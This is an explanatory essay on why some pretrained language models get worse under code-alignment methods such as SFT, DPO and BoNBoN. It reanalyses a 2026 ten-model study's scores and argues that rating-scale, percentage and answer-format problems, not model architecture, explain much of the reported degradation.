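# Why some pretrained models degrade under alignment methods that work on others

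## Base models, alignment methods and what counts as degradation

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large body of writing and program code, which produces a base model, or pretrained model. They then train it further to follow instructions or give the kind of answer people prefer. This second step is called alignment, though the word has wider meanings elsewhere in AI research. Developers apply several alignment methods to many different base models, and a method that improves one model can leave another unchanged or make it worse. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) applied two alignment methods for code to five open models and their instruction-tuned versions, and concluded that certain models are fundamentally incompatible with such training. Whether they are right depends on what the methods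 do and how degradation is defined.

### From raw text to a base model

Language models are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Pretraining repeats this operation over a vast amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full process for two recent models from the Allen Institute for AI. It describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training on text selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then a last stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that extends the length of input the model can handle. For the larger model, these three stages took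 about 47 days, and the alignment that followed took about nine.

The team also included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for alignment. A base model may therefore already have been trained on the kind of material that alignment uses. Researchers usually don't know how much of this material a given model was trained on because, as Ettinger and colleagues complain, most reinforcement learning research relies on open-weight models released without their pretraining or mid-training data.

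A small programming task from HumanEval makes the methods easier to compare. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In this task, the function must take a list of whole numbers and add up the odd numbers in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the right answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 at positions 0 and 2. A function that counts from one would select 8 and 1 instead, and return 1 because 8 is not odd. Each problem comes with a handful of tests that catch such mistakes.

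Codex, the model in that paper, was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. Given the function's opening lines and a description, the 12-billion-parameter version completed this task correctly in 17% of attempts. It also tended to go on to write functions that weren't requested, so Chen and colleagues cut the output off wherever a new one began. This behavior is typical of base models, which may follow an exercise with another exercise as readily as with a solution if their training text often did so. Before alignment, a base model has part of the skill but a much weaker habit of answering the request and then stopping.

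### What each method does to the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on different text. The trainer supplies the request with a correct function, and the update makes each token of that function more probable after that request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes SFT on about 13,000 prompts and answers written by hired labellers. Such data doesn't include the version that counts from one, so nothing in it marks that version as wrong.

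Comparisons between answers supply that missing signal. In the rest of the InstructGPT procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers ranked the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then moved the first model towards answers that scored well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO trains on pairs of answers. Here, the correct function is the chosen answer and the one that counts from one is the rejected answer. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference, to discourage large departures from it. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly carry the most weight.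 The reference is normally a model that has already had SFT. Where none was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by first fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

BoNBoN builds on best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. The model writes n answers, the answers are ranked, and the best is returned. If the ranking has no ties, an answer picked this way beats an ordinary answer from the same model with probability n/(n+1), or 8/9 when n is eight, but every request then requires generating eight answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, therefore trained the model to give best-of-n answers at the first attempt. On the list task, this means sampling eight functions, training on the best as in SFT, and also contrasting the best with the worst, much as DPO does. The contrast alone fixes only the ratio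 of their probabilities, so training can satisfy it by making both less probable, as long as the worst falls faster. Gui and colleagues saw this happen, with the lost probability going to very long answers. The SFT-style training is meant to keep the best answer's probability from falling.

Those experiments covered dialogue and summaries, and used a reward model to rank the responses. Ranking is harder for code, because tests that only pass or fail a function produce almost nothing but ties. At a success rate of 17%, about 23 in every 100 batches of eight contain no correct function. The "best" answer in such a batch is still wrong, and a trainer who does not filter it out trains the model on an error.

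Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the tests directly. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under that name, keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a checking program. For code, the check is a test suite and the reward is 1 or 0 (*DéjàQ*, 2026). Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the reference. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several functions for the same request and the update compares them with each other. If two of eight pass, those two become more probable and the other six less probable. RLVR learns only from the model's own attempts, whereas SFT can train the model on a function it would never have written.

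### Starting from the base model or from the instruction-tuned one

Developers usually apply several of these methods in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and reported gains at each stage. They also trained a separate set of RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so that researchers could study how pretraining data affects the outcome. Researchers outside the large laboratories often start with an instruction-tuned model that a developer has released and add another round of training.

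Whether an experiment starts from a base model or an instruction-tuned one changes what it measures. CodeLlama-7b, a code model from Meta, scored 0.030 on HumanEval in Sivapiran and Uddin's tests, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.390. A base model that scores 0.030 can improve a great deal just by learning to answer in the expected form. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and training and found moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic when reasoning training began from a base model. They attributed much of this to better instruction following. When training began from an instruction-tuned model, small datasets changed little in either direction, and the researchers could find no single factor that explained the gains and losses with large datasets.

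If an instruction-tuned model gets worse, that is weak evidence about its pretraining, because the new training may have undone some of the developer's earlier alignment, which is rarely public in full. A failure that starts from the base model points more directly to pretraining, though the choice of data and training settings can also cause it.

### Three outcomes under one word

The simplest kind of degradation is a lower score on the task the training was meant to improve. When Sivapiran and Uddin trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of passing and failing code, its HumanEval score fell from 0.610 to 0.561.

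A model can also degrade by forgetting: it may do well on the trained task but lose a skill it had elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues observed this in InstructGPT, whose scores fell on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation even though labellers liked its answers better. They called this loss on other tasks an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing some pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), however, reports that on OpenLLaMA-3B the techniques that limited forgetting often weakened the alignment too. The best compromise came from averaging the model's weights from before and after alignment training.

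What a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on the task it is trained on. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of the small model OLMo-1B on one task at a time. Training on classification, where the answer is a label, cut performance on text-generation tasks by 61.4% on average. Training on generation left classification performance roughly unchanged, but the base model had scored near chance on the classification tasks, so its performance had little room to fall.

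An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others scores the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers item by item. A question answered correctly before training and wrongly after it counts as forgotten, and the reverse counts as a gain. They then subtract what guessing alone would produce, since two models that both guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% "forgetting" between them. Some of the remaining apparent forgetting comes from answer format. Certain models trained on code reasoning put their answers inside Python code or gave a number where the test expected a letter, and the grading program marked these items wrong whether or not the model had retained the knowledge.

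"Degradation" is also used when a model's performance hasn't fallen but the model fails to gain from training that helps others. Sun and Dredze tested their models on datasets that differed from the training data but posed the same kind of task. OLMo-1B improved at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama3-8B improved slightly at writing questions and not at all on the other tasks. Llama3-8B may have had less room to improve, since Sun and Dredze also found that fine-tuning adds least where a model already performs well. The two models were also trained with different numbers of passes over the data, batch sizes and learning rates, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the settings.

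### Pass@1 and pass@k

For code, the usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. One could measure it by drawing k answers per problem and looking, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer.

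Suppose a model writes 64 versions of the list function and 2 are correct. Pass@1 is 2/64, or 0.03. For k = 8, the fraction C(62, 8)/C(64, 8) reduces to (56 × 55)/(64 × 63), which is 0.76, so pass@8 is about 0.24. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 2/64)^8 gives 0.22. It would be exact if 2/64 were the model's true success rate, but 2/64 is an estimate, and with an estimated rate the result is too low on average.

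Whether a model got worse can depend on whether it is measured by pass@1 or pass@k. If a model solves each of two problems half the time before training, and afterward always solves one and never the other, its average pass@1 stays at 0.5 but its pass@8 drops from 0.996 to 0.5. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, also affects the scores. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Using a single temperature to compare a model before and after training may therefore favor one score over the other.

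### Relative and absolute change

Many papers report the change in a score as a percentage of the score before training, which works badly when the starting score is close to zero. Sivapiran and Uddin graded code quality with CODAL-Bench, a set of 500 problems on which a language model rates each answer on a ten-point scale. SFT raised the base version of Llama-3-8B from 0.03 to 0.05, which is a 67% increase but, as they point out, a gain of only 0.02 points out of ten. The same gain would be a 0.3% increase for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which scored 7.59. The 67% is also partly due to rounding, because averaging the five component scores gives 0.034 and 0.050, an increase of 47%.

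Percentage losses also look larger when the starting score is low. CodeLlama-7b's HumanEval score fell from 0.030 to 0.018 after DPO, a 40% loss that Sivapiran and Uddin call catastrophic. On 164 problems, that means three solved instead of five. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fall from 0.610 to 0.561 is a loss of only 8%, but it means 92 solved instead of 100. Averages of percentages, such as the 61.4% in Sun and Dredze, can mislead for the same reason, because one dataset with a very low starting score can dominate the mean. Absolute change is harder to compare when starting scores are high, because a model at 0.95 has almost no room to improve. Reporting the starting score and the number of problems resolves most of these ambiguities, and a percentage is almost uninterpretable without them.

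These definitions make the question testable. An experiment can keep the alignment method, its settings, its starting point and the scoring constant, vary the base model, and check which property of that model, measured before alignment, predicts whether the score will rise, stall or fall. With BoNBoN and RLVR, however, the training data still differs between models because each model generates its own training answers, so a weaker model may learn from worse ones.

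## One alignment recipe applied to ten models

Sivapiran and Uddin came close to running this experiment. They put five base models and their instruction-tuned versions through the same sequence of training, and tested all ten before and after. Four of the base models are code models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7b, and deepseek-coder 1.3b and 7b. The fifth, Llama-3-8B, is general-purpose. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

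### From a model's own code to training pairs

The researchers built their preference pairs with a modified version of SelfCodeAlign, a method in which a model writes its own training data. They took functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and had a model list the programming concepts in each function, write an instruction from those concepts, and write several answers to it. They ran the answers, then randomly picked one that passed as the chosen answer and one that failed as the rejected answer. Each model trained on data it had generated itself because the SelfCodeAlign paper had found that models learn more efficiently from text resembling their own output.

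A second round used different prompts to produce pairs about code quality, divided equally among instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability and style. Sivapiran and Uddin describe no separate step for judging which answer is more readable or better explained. If they again paired a passing answer with a failing one, the answers in each quality pair differed mainly in correctness.

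The paper lists ten datasets, two for each of the five families, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version apparently shared the same pairs. It is unclear which version generated them. If the base version did, the instruction-tuned models were trained to imitate a weaker model in their first stage, which could lower their scores regardless of their pretraining.

In that first stage, the researchers ran SFT on the chosen answers for about 120,000 steps. They then trained the resulting model with either DPO, for another 120,000 steps, or BoNBoN. They settled on 120,000 after pilot runs in which longer training kept lowering the error on the training data but not on held-out data. They equate this with two passes through the data, which implies one example per step for a dataset of 60,000 pairs. At that rate, the same number of steps would have given the models somewhat different amounts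 of training, since deepseek-coder-1.3b, with only 32,768 functional pairs, would have gone through its data more than three and a half times, and CodeLlama-7b, with 70,435, fewer than two.

BoNBoN's training pairs were also less informative here than in its original form, because they match any passing answer with any failing one instead of the best answer with the worst.

The researchers measured correctness with HumanEval, MBPP, EvalPerf and EvoEval. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, 378 in its extended version. EvalPerf has 118 tasks and measures how many solutions reach a reference level of efficiency. EvoEval has 828 problems, modified from existing ones so that a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers also ran stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests per problem. They measured quality with CODAL-Bench, using GPT-3.5 as the judge.

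### Gains and losses

The table gives HumanEval results as problems solved out of 164, calculated from the published pass@1 scores, and CODAL-Bench results as average ratings out of ten.

| Model | HumanEval before | after DPO | after BoNBoN | CODAL-Bench before | after DPO | after BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 61 | 87 | 85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 100 | 92 | 89 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
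| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 118 | 121 | 123 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 140 | 140 | 140 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| CodeLlama-7b, base | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| CodeLlama-7b, instruction-tuned | 64 | 61 | 59 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b, base | 55 | 56 | 60 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b, instruction-tuned | 109 | 109 | 105 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
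| deepseek-coder-7b, base | 76 | 72 | 68 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| deepseek-coder-7b, instruction-tuned | 118 | 120 | 114 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

Llama-3-8B shows the sharpest contrast. With DPO, its base version rises from 0.372 to 0.530 on HumanEval, while its instruction-tuned version falls from 0.610 to 0.561. The base version also improves on MBPP (0.630 to 0.690) and EvalPerf (6.5% to 11.5%). Across all the correctness tests and both methods, 22 of the instruction-tuned version's 24 final scores are lower than where it started. Yet it makes the largest gain of any model on CODAL-Bench, from 5.42 to 6.53, so whether alignment degraded it depends on the test.

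The instruction-tuned Qwen model's scores hardly change on either measure. With BoNBoN, CodeLlama-7b-Instruct's score on CODAL-Bench drops from 0.60 to 0.37, a loss of 38%, and the model gets worse on all five aspects of quality. Sivapiran and Uddin attribute this to "fundamental incompatibilities between model architecture and alignment techniques". However, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2026) had earlier improved the same model with DPO in *CodeUltraFeedback*, and there is reason to doubt the starting score of 0.60. The model's results on the correctness tests are mixed. With DPO, it solves three fewer HumanEval problems, but its score rises from 43.7% to 47.3% on EvalPerf and from 0.10 to 0.14 on EvoEval's Difficult category.

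Most of the CODAL-Bench loss came from SFT, before any preference optimisation. Training the model to reproduce passing answers lowered its score from 0.60 to 0.40; DPO then raised it to 0.44, and BoNBoN lowered it to 0.37. An explanation of the loss therefore needs to start with SFT. SFT also accounts for much of the best result in the study. The Llama base model gained 26 HumanEval problems under DPO, and 16 of those gains were already present after SFT.

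### Five solved problems becoming three

The CodeLlama base model's fall from five solved HumanEval problems to three could easily be chance. If only two problems changed, and each was equally likely to be gained or lost, both would be losses a quarter of the time. The Llama base model's gain of 26 problems is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if training had made it lose all 61 problems it could solve and gain 87 others, that split would be about two standard deviations from an even one, and the same net gain with less turnover would be stronger evidence of a real improvement.

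Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss of eight problems falls in between. If it lost eight and gained none, chance is a poor explanation (1 in 256). If it lost 20 and gained 12, chance alone, with gains and losses equally likely, would produce a result at least that bad about one time in ten. The totals are consistent with either case. The loss is credible because it recurs on almost every other correctness test.

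CodeLlama's other scores suggest that something besides coding ability lowered its HumanEval score. Before alignment, its base version scored 0.556 on MBPP, slightly above its own instruction-tuned version and close to the 0.579 of deepseek-coder-1.3b. Yet CodeLlama solved only five HumanEval problems, compared with 55 for the small DeepSeek model. A model that can write correct functions for about 210 short Python problems should solve more than five on HumanEval. The more likely problem is the format of its answers. For example, its code may run on past the end of the function, or the grading program may fail to extract it. On MBPP, where format evidently caused less trouble, DPO raised the CodeLlama base model's score to 0.608, or about 20 more problems solved.

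The order of the training examples and the random choice of answers for each pair can also change the finished model. Researchers usually measure this effect by repeating the training with different random seeds. Sivapiran and Uddin report no repeated runs or error bars, and they don't give the learning rate, the batch size or the strength with which DPO held each model to its reference. Sivapiran's master's thesis, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), reprints the study almost word for word, with some scores to an extra decimal place, but adds none of these details. In the thesis's other study, on prompts for secure code, Sivapiran averaged one of the two main scores over ten runs, but those runs repeated only the generation from finished models, not the training.

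DPO and BoNBoN both started from the same SFT model, so their results are not independent. A single bad SFT run would make both look like failures.

The judge is another source of error in the CODAL-Bench ratings. To choose one, the researchers compared ratings from three language models with human ratings on 200 problems. GPT-3.5 did best, coming within three points of the human rating 85% of the time, but three points is a wide margin on a ten-point scale. With a one-point margin, its Cohen's kappa was only 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over 500 problems cancels much of the random error in single ratings, but not a consistent bias, such as marking one model's layout harshly.

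Sivapiran and Uddin are also inconsistent about the rating scale, defining each rating as a whole number from 1 to 10 but elsewhere describing the scale as 0 to 10. Several of their averages are below 1, which is impossible on a 1-to-10 scale. If the judge gave whole numbers and could give zero, at least 40% of CodeLlama-7b-Instruct's answers got zero before training and at least 63% did after BoNBoN. For the Llama base model, the minimum is 97%. With so many zeros, the average may mostly reflect how often a model produces anything the judge can grade, rather than how readable or well explained its code is.

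### Summary figures that conflict with the scores

Sivapiran and Uddin put the risk of degradation at 20% for instruction-tuned models and 0% for base models. The 0% can't be right for correctness. Besides CodeLlama's fall from five problems to three, the base version of deepseek-coder-7b fell from 76 to 72 with DPO and to 68 with BoNBoN. Across both methods, 41 of the base models' 120 final correctness scores are below the starting score. The two percentages do fit the average quality scores on CODAL-Bench, where one of the five instruction-tuned models dropped sharply and none of the five base models did.

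The paper's success rates are also inconsistent. In the summary, alignment improved the instruction-tuned models on correctness in 51% of cases, but in the body of the paper, 15.8% of cases are improvements, 36.8% are flat and 47.4% are losses. A count of all 120 final scores for these models shows that alignment made their code less correct more often than more correct, with 68 losses, 14 ties and 38 improvements. The researchers may have counted different subsets or ignored very small changes, but they don't explain how they arrived at either set of percentages.

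At least one row of the results looks like a copying error. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B have identical scores after BoNBoN on five of the seven EvoEval categories, although they started far apart (0.17 and 0.32 on the Difficult category, for example). The thesis has the same five matching pairs. One of the study's most striking gains, the base model's 94% improvement on Difficult, depends on this row. With DPO, the same model improved by about 24% on that category, from 0.17 to 0.21.

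The general conclusion that aligned base models remain worse than instruction-tuned ones also has exceptions. On MBPP, the aligned Llama base model scores 0.690, against 0.646 for the untouched instruction-tuned version, and CodeLlama shows the same pattern (0.608 against 0.548).

### Stability and plasticity

Sivapiran and Uddin explain the overall pattern as a tradeoff between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep what was already learned. The idea comes from neuroscience and from research on networks that learn one task after another, and it holds that a system that learns easily also tends to forget easily. They argue that base models are plastic and unstable, so they can gain a lot from alignment, while instruction tuning makes a model more stable and less plastic, which leaves it less to gain. As evidence, they report an average relative improvement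 in correctness of 28.8% for base models and 4.9% for instruction-tuned ones. They also point to the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which stayed at about 7.6 on CODAL-Bench whatever they did to it.

Much of this contrast comes from expressing gains as percentages of low starting scores. The paper reports an average gain on CODAL-Bench of 42.3% for base models and 42.3% for instruction-tuned ones, which can't both be right if the sentence is meant to show a difference. Averaging each base model's best percentage gain after any stage of training reproduces the first figure, but the same calculation for the instruction-tuned models gives about −1%. In points on the ten-point scale, the base models gained 0.19 on average and the instruction-tuned models 0.20. The second average comes entirely from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it doesn't show that instruction-tuned models are generally easy to improve.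 But the supposed gap in plasticity disappears when gains are measured in points.

On HumanEval, a gap between the base and instruction-tuned models remains in absolute terms, but one model accounts for most of it. With the better of DPO and BoNBoN for each model, the base models gained six problems on average and the instruction-tuned models lost about two. Without the Llama family, the base models gained one problem on average and the instruction-tuned models barely changed.

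The account's prediction about stability fits the results less well. If instruction tuning makes a model stable, later training should do it little harm, and the heavy losses should be among the base models. Sivapiran and Uddin instead find a higher rate of catastrophic failure among the instruction-tuned models. Higher starting scores could explain this, since a model that starts higher has more to lose, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did on HumanEval. But starting scores would then explain both the small gains and the large losses, leaving little for stability and plasticity to explain.

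The researchers also infer each model's plasticity from the gains that plasticity is supposed to explain. They could measure it independently by how far the model's outputs or weights move for a given amount of training. Stability would need a separate test, ideally on skills outside the training data, but all the benchmarks here test code. Comparing results item by item, as Harmon and colleagues did, would at least separate problems a model forgot from problems it never solved.

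Sivapiran and Uddin reject forgetting as an explanation. They note that scores sometimes fell during SFT, a drop they also propose as an early warning of failure. Because this happened in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, they conclude that the cause must be incompatibility, not forgetting brought on by retraining a finished model. But base models also have skills to forget, and by the researchers' own account they are less stable than instruction-tuned models, so we would expect forgetting to lower scores in both.

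### Architecture and size

The study's results can be used to check the claim about architecture. A model's architecture is the number and width of its layers and how they connect. Instruction tuning changes only the weights, so each base model has the same architecture as its instruction-tuned version. On CODAL-Bench, BoNBoN raised CodeLlama's base version from 0.48 to 0.84 and lowered its instruction-tuned version from 0.60 to 0.37. If the architecture were incompatible with the method, both versions should have got worse. Llama-3-8B's two versions also moved in opposite directions on HumanEval, with larger numbers of solved problems. Architecture might still matter in combination with something else, but the difference between the two CodeLlama results has to come from what Meta's instruction tuning did to the weights, from how well the shared training data suited each version, or from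 chance.

Sivapiran and Uddin chose the models partly to represent distinct architectures, but they don't name any feature of CodeLlama's design that the others lack. All five are decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text from left to right. The study doesn't include an experiment that varies the architecture while keeping the pretraining data fixed, so a single model family's failure can't be attributed to its architecture.

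The evidence for an effect of size is only slightly stronger. DeepSeek's is the only family with two sizes, and the researchers report that the larger base model responded 6.4 times as strongly as the smaller one on CODAL-Bench, based on gains of 0.32 and 0.05 points. In percentages, which they use almost everywhere else, the gains are 27.8% for the larger model and 26.3% for the smaller. On HumanEval, the smaller base model solved five more problems after alignment with BoNBoN, while the larger one solved eight fewer. The researchers still conclude that architecture and size "correlate more strongly with alignment success" than the choice between a base and an instruction-tuned model, but they give no correlation coefficient for any of the three.

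They also propose the starting score as a predictor, and suggest that models below about 0.10 pass@1 can't be aligned effectively. Some lower limit is plausible, particularly for a method that trains on the model's own passing answers. In this study, however, only the CodeLlama base model starts below 0.10 on HumanEval, and its dataset of passing and failing answers was the largest of the five. Evidently the base model could produce plenty of passing code, or its instruction-tuned version could, if that version wrote the pairs. The starting score doesn't predict the outcome well above the threshold either. The larger DeepSeek base model started with a higher score than both the smaller one and Llama-3-8B, but it was the only one of the three to get worse.

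### One set of settings for every model

The comparison shows that models can respond very differently to the same nominal recipe. The Llama base model's improvement and its instruction-tuned version's decline are both too broad to be luck in the choice of test problems. The comparison can't identify the cause, because the five families differ simultaneously in pretraining text, size, earlier alignment and the preference pairs they learned from. With only five families and at least four such differences, almost any explanation could fit the results.

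The training settings may also be a cause. Sivapiran and Uddin describe one training length for all ten models and no tuning of any setting for an individual model. They chose that length from pilot runs but don't say which model or models they used. A learning rate that suits an unaligned base model may damage one that its developer has already trained carefully, and a model that fails at one rate may improve at a lower one. Calling a model incompatible with a method would require seeing it fail across a reasonable range of learning rates and training lengths, with a few seeds at each.

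Swapping training data between models would be equally informative. If CodeLlama-7b-Instruct still got worse when trained on pairs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, the quality of its own pairs would probably not be the cause. If it improved, the 2026 result would mainly reflect the data that CodeLlama generates. Sivapiran lists this kind of transfer between models as something the study did not explore.

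## Whether code models are more prone to degradation

Sivapiran and Uddin based their claim of incompatibility on CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, whose CODAL-Bench rating fell after alignment. Weyssow and colleagues, who created CODAL-Bench, had reported in 2024 that SFT and DPO raised the same model's rating from 6.00 to 7.36 and its HumanEval score from 37.9% to 43.1%. Miao, Gao and colleagues also improved the model's HumanEval score, from 39.0% to 42.7%, in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

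The disagreement bears on whether heavy pretraining on code makes a model more likely to get worse under alignment. CodeLlama ought to be a good test case. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta made the model by training the general-purpose Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. Two of the three groups had no trouble improving it, which would be odd if that training had left it fragile.

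### Three attempts to align CodeLlama-7b-Instruct

All three groups used DPO on the same released model, but they trained it on very different material.

| | Weyssow and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Sivapiran and Uddin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the paired answers | four models per request, drawn from a pool of 14 | CodeLlama-7b-Instruct | CodeLlama-7b, base or instruction-tuned |
| Chosen over rejected because of | GPT-3.5's rating | passing the tests | passing the tests |
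| Number of pairs | 9,500 | about 3,000 | about 70,000 for correctness, 73,000 for quality |
| SFT before DPO | about 96,000 answers by GPT-4 | none | the chosen answers |
| HumanEval: start, after SFT, after DPO | 37.9%, 51.2%, 43.1% | 39.0%, no SFT, 42.7% | 39.0%, 40.9%, 37.2% |
| CODAL-Bench: start, after SFT, after DPO | 6.00, 6.51, 7.36 | not used | 0.60, 0.40, 0.44 |

The SFT data probably matters most for correctness. Weyssow and colleagues trained the model on answers written by GPT-4, a much stronger model, and that alone raised the HumanEval score by 13 points. Sivapiran and Uddin trained CodeLlama on its own passing answers, and the score rose by 2 points, or three problems. Miao and colleagues also trained a model only on its own passing answers, as a comparison with DPO, and the number of problems it solved fell from 64 to 59.

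CodeLlama-7b-Instruct may have had little left to learn from its own answers, because Meta had already trained it on answers from Code Llama 7B. Rozière and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write 62,000 interview-style questions, and removing duplicates left about 52,000. Code Llama 7B then wrote tests and ten solutions for each question, and they added the first solution that passed to the training set, which came to about 14,000 examples. Sivapiran and Uddin's SFT stage largely repeated that step at greater length.

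DPO had similar effects on HumanEval scores across studies that applied it at the same stage. Weyssow and colleagues also ran it directly on the released CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, without SFT, and the score rose by 4.4 points. Miao and colleagues did the same with their own preference pairs, and the score rose by 3.7 points. Sivapiran and Uddin always ran SFT first, so they have no result for DPO alone. DPO after SFT lowered the score in both studies that tried it, from 51.2% to 43.1% in one and from 40.9% to 37.2% in the other.

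Both studies found that correctness rose after SFT and then fell after DPO, although their results seem to contradict each other. Weyssow and colleagues' final score was still above the starting point because SFT on GPT-4's answers had added 13 points, more than DPO removed. They suggest that DPO reduced accuracy because their preference pairs rewarded style and clarity whether or not the code worked. That can't be the full explanation, since Sivapiran and Uddin's correctness pairs contrasted passing code with failing code and the score still fell.

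The amount of training also differed. Five passes over 9,500 pairs amount to 47,500 comparisons, while 120,000 steps of DPO require at least 120,000. But Weyssow and colleagues' model had already overfitted after five passes, ranking every training pair correctly, and its ratings still improved. Long training alone is therefore a weak explanation for a drop in ratings.

The two groups may also have changed different amounts of the model. Weyssow and colleagues used QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. This let them run everything on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Sivapiran and Uddin don't say whether they used such a method or trained all the weights. If they trained all of them, their model could have changed more from the version Meta released and lost more of what Meta had taught it.

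### The starting score of 0.60

None of these differences in training can explain the largest gap between the studies, because it was there before training began. Sivapiran and Uddin's scores for the untouched model on HumanEval, MBPP and the stricter version of MBPP match those of Miao and colleagues to the third decimal place. On CODAL-Bench, however, the model gets 6.00 in one study and 0.60 in the other.

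A harsher judge is an unlikely cause. Both groups used GPT-3.5 as the judge. In their main results, Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each answer with a reference answer it had written itself. When they replaced those references with GPT-4's, which set a higher standard, the model's rating dropped from 6.00 to 5.46. When GPT-4 was also the judge, the rating dropped to 4.72, still nearly eight times Sivapiran and Uddin's figure.

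A harsher judge would also have marked down other models. Weyssow and colleagues rated DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct 6.70 on average, and Sivapiran and Uddin rated a slightly later DeepSeek model of similar size 6.19. The two sets of ratings are therefore roughly comparable for DeepSeek but differ tenfold for CodeLlama. In the ten-model study, CodeLlama-7b-Instruct is the only instruction-tuned model to score below 3. Its score of 0.60 is much closer to its base version's 0.48 than to the scores of the other instruction-tuned models.

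The most likely explanation is that the judge couldn't grade most of CodeLlama's answers. Instruction-tuned models are trained to respond to requests enclosed in particular markers. If an evaluation program omits the markers or uses another model's, the model may repeat the request, continue it, or stop immediately. Sivapiran and Uddin don't describe the prompt format they used for any model. The program that extracts the answer or reads the judge's rating could also be at fault.

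If ungradable answers counted as zero and the rest averaged 6.00, as in the earlier study, an overall average of 0.60 would mean that 10% of answers were gradable. If DPO raised the average for gradable answers to 7.36, again as in the earlier study, but reduced the share of gradable answers to 6%, the overall average would fall to 0.44, which is the figure Sivapiran and Uddin report.

The published averages are consistent with a model whose code got better while more of its answers became unreadable to the grader. These shares are inferred because Sivapiran and Uddin don't report how many answers received a zero. Counting the zeros among the 500 ratings would test the idea directly.

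Meta's own results support the suspicion that the base version's HumanEval score of 3.0% in the ten-model study is also an error. Rozière and colleagues measured 33.5% (55 problems solved) for the base version and 12.2% for the Llama 2 model they started from. If 3.0% were right, training on 500 billion tokens of mostly code would have made the model much worse at coding. On MBPP, the ten-model study's score of 55.6% is higher than the 41.4% that Rozière and colleagues measured with three solved examples in the prompt.

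Sivapiran and Uddin suggest a minimum starting score of 0.10 for alignment. If Meta's HumanEval figure replaces theirs, all ten models start at or above that minimum.

Format errors can easily be mistaken for differences between models. Rozière and colleagues tested two versions of their 13B instruction-tuned model, one trained with 14,000 self-generated examples and one without. When the MBPP prompt contained three solved examples, the version trained with the data scored 49.4% and the other scored 46.2%. When the prompt contained no examples and asked for the code between a pair of tags, the scores were 40.2% and 20.4%, mostly because the version without the data often failed to use the tags. At 7B, leaving out the same data made almost no difference to either score. The tagged results alone would therefore exaggerate how much more the 13B model depended on this data than the 7B model did.

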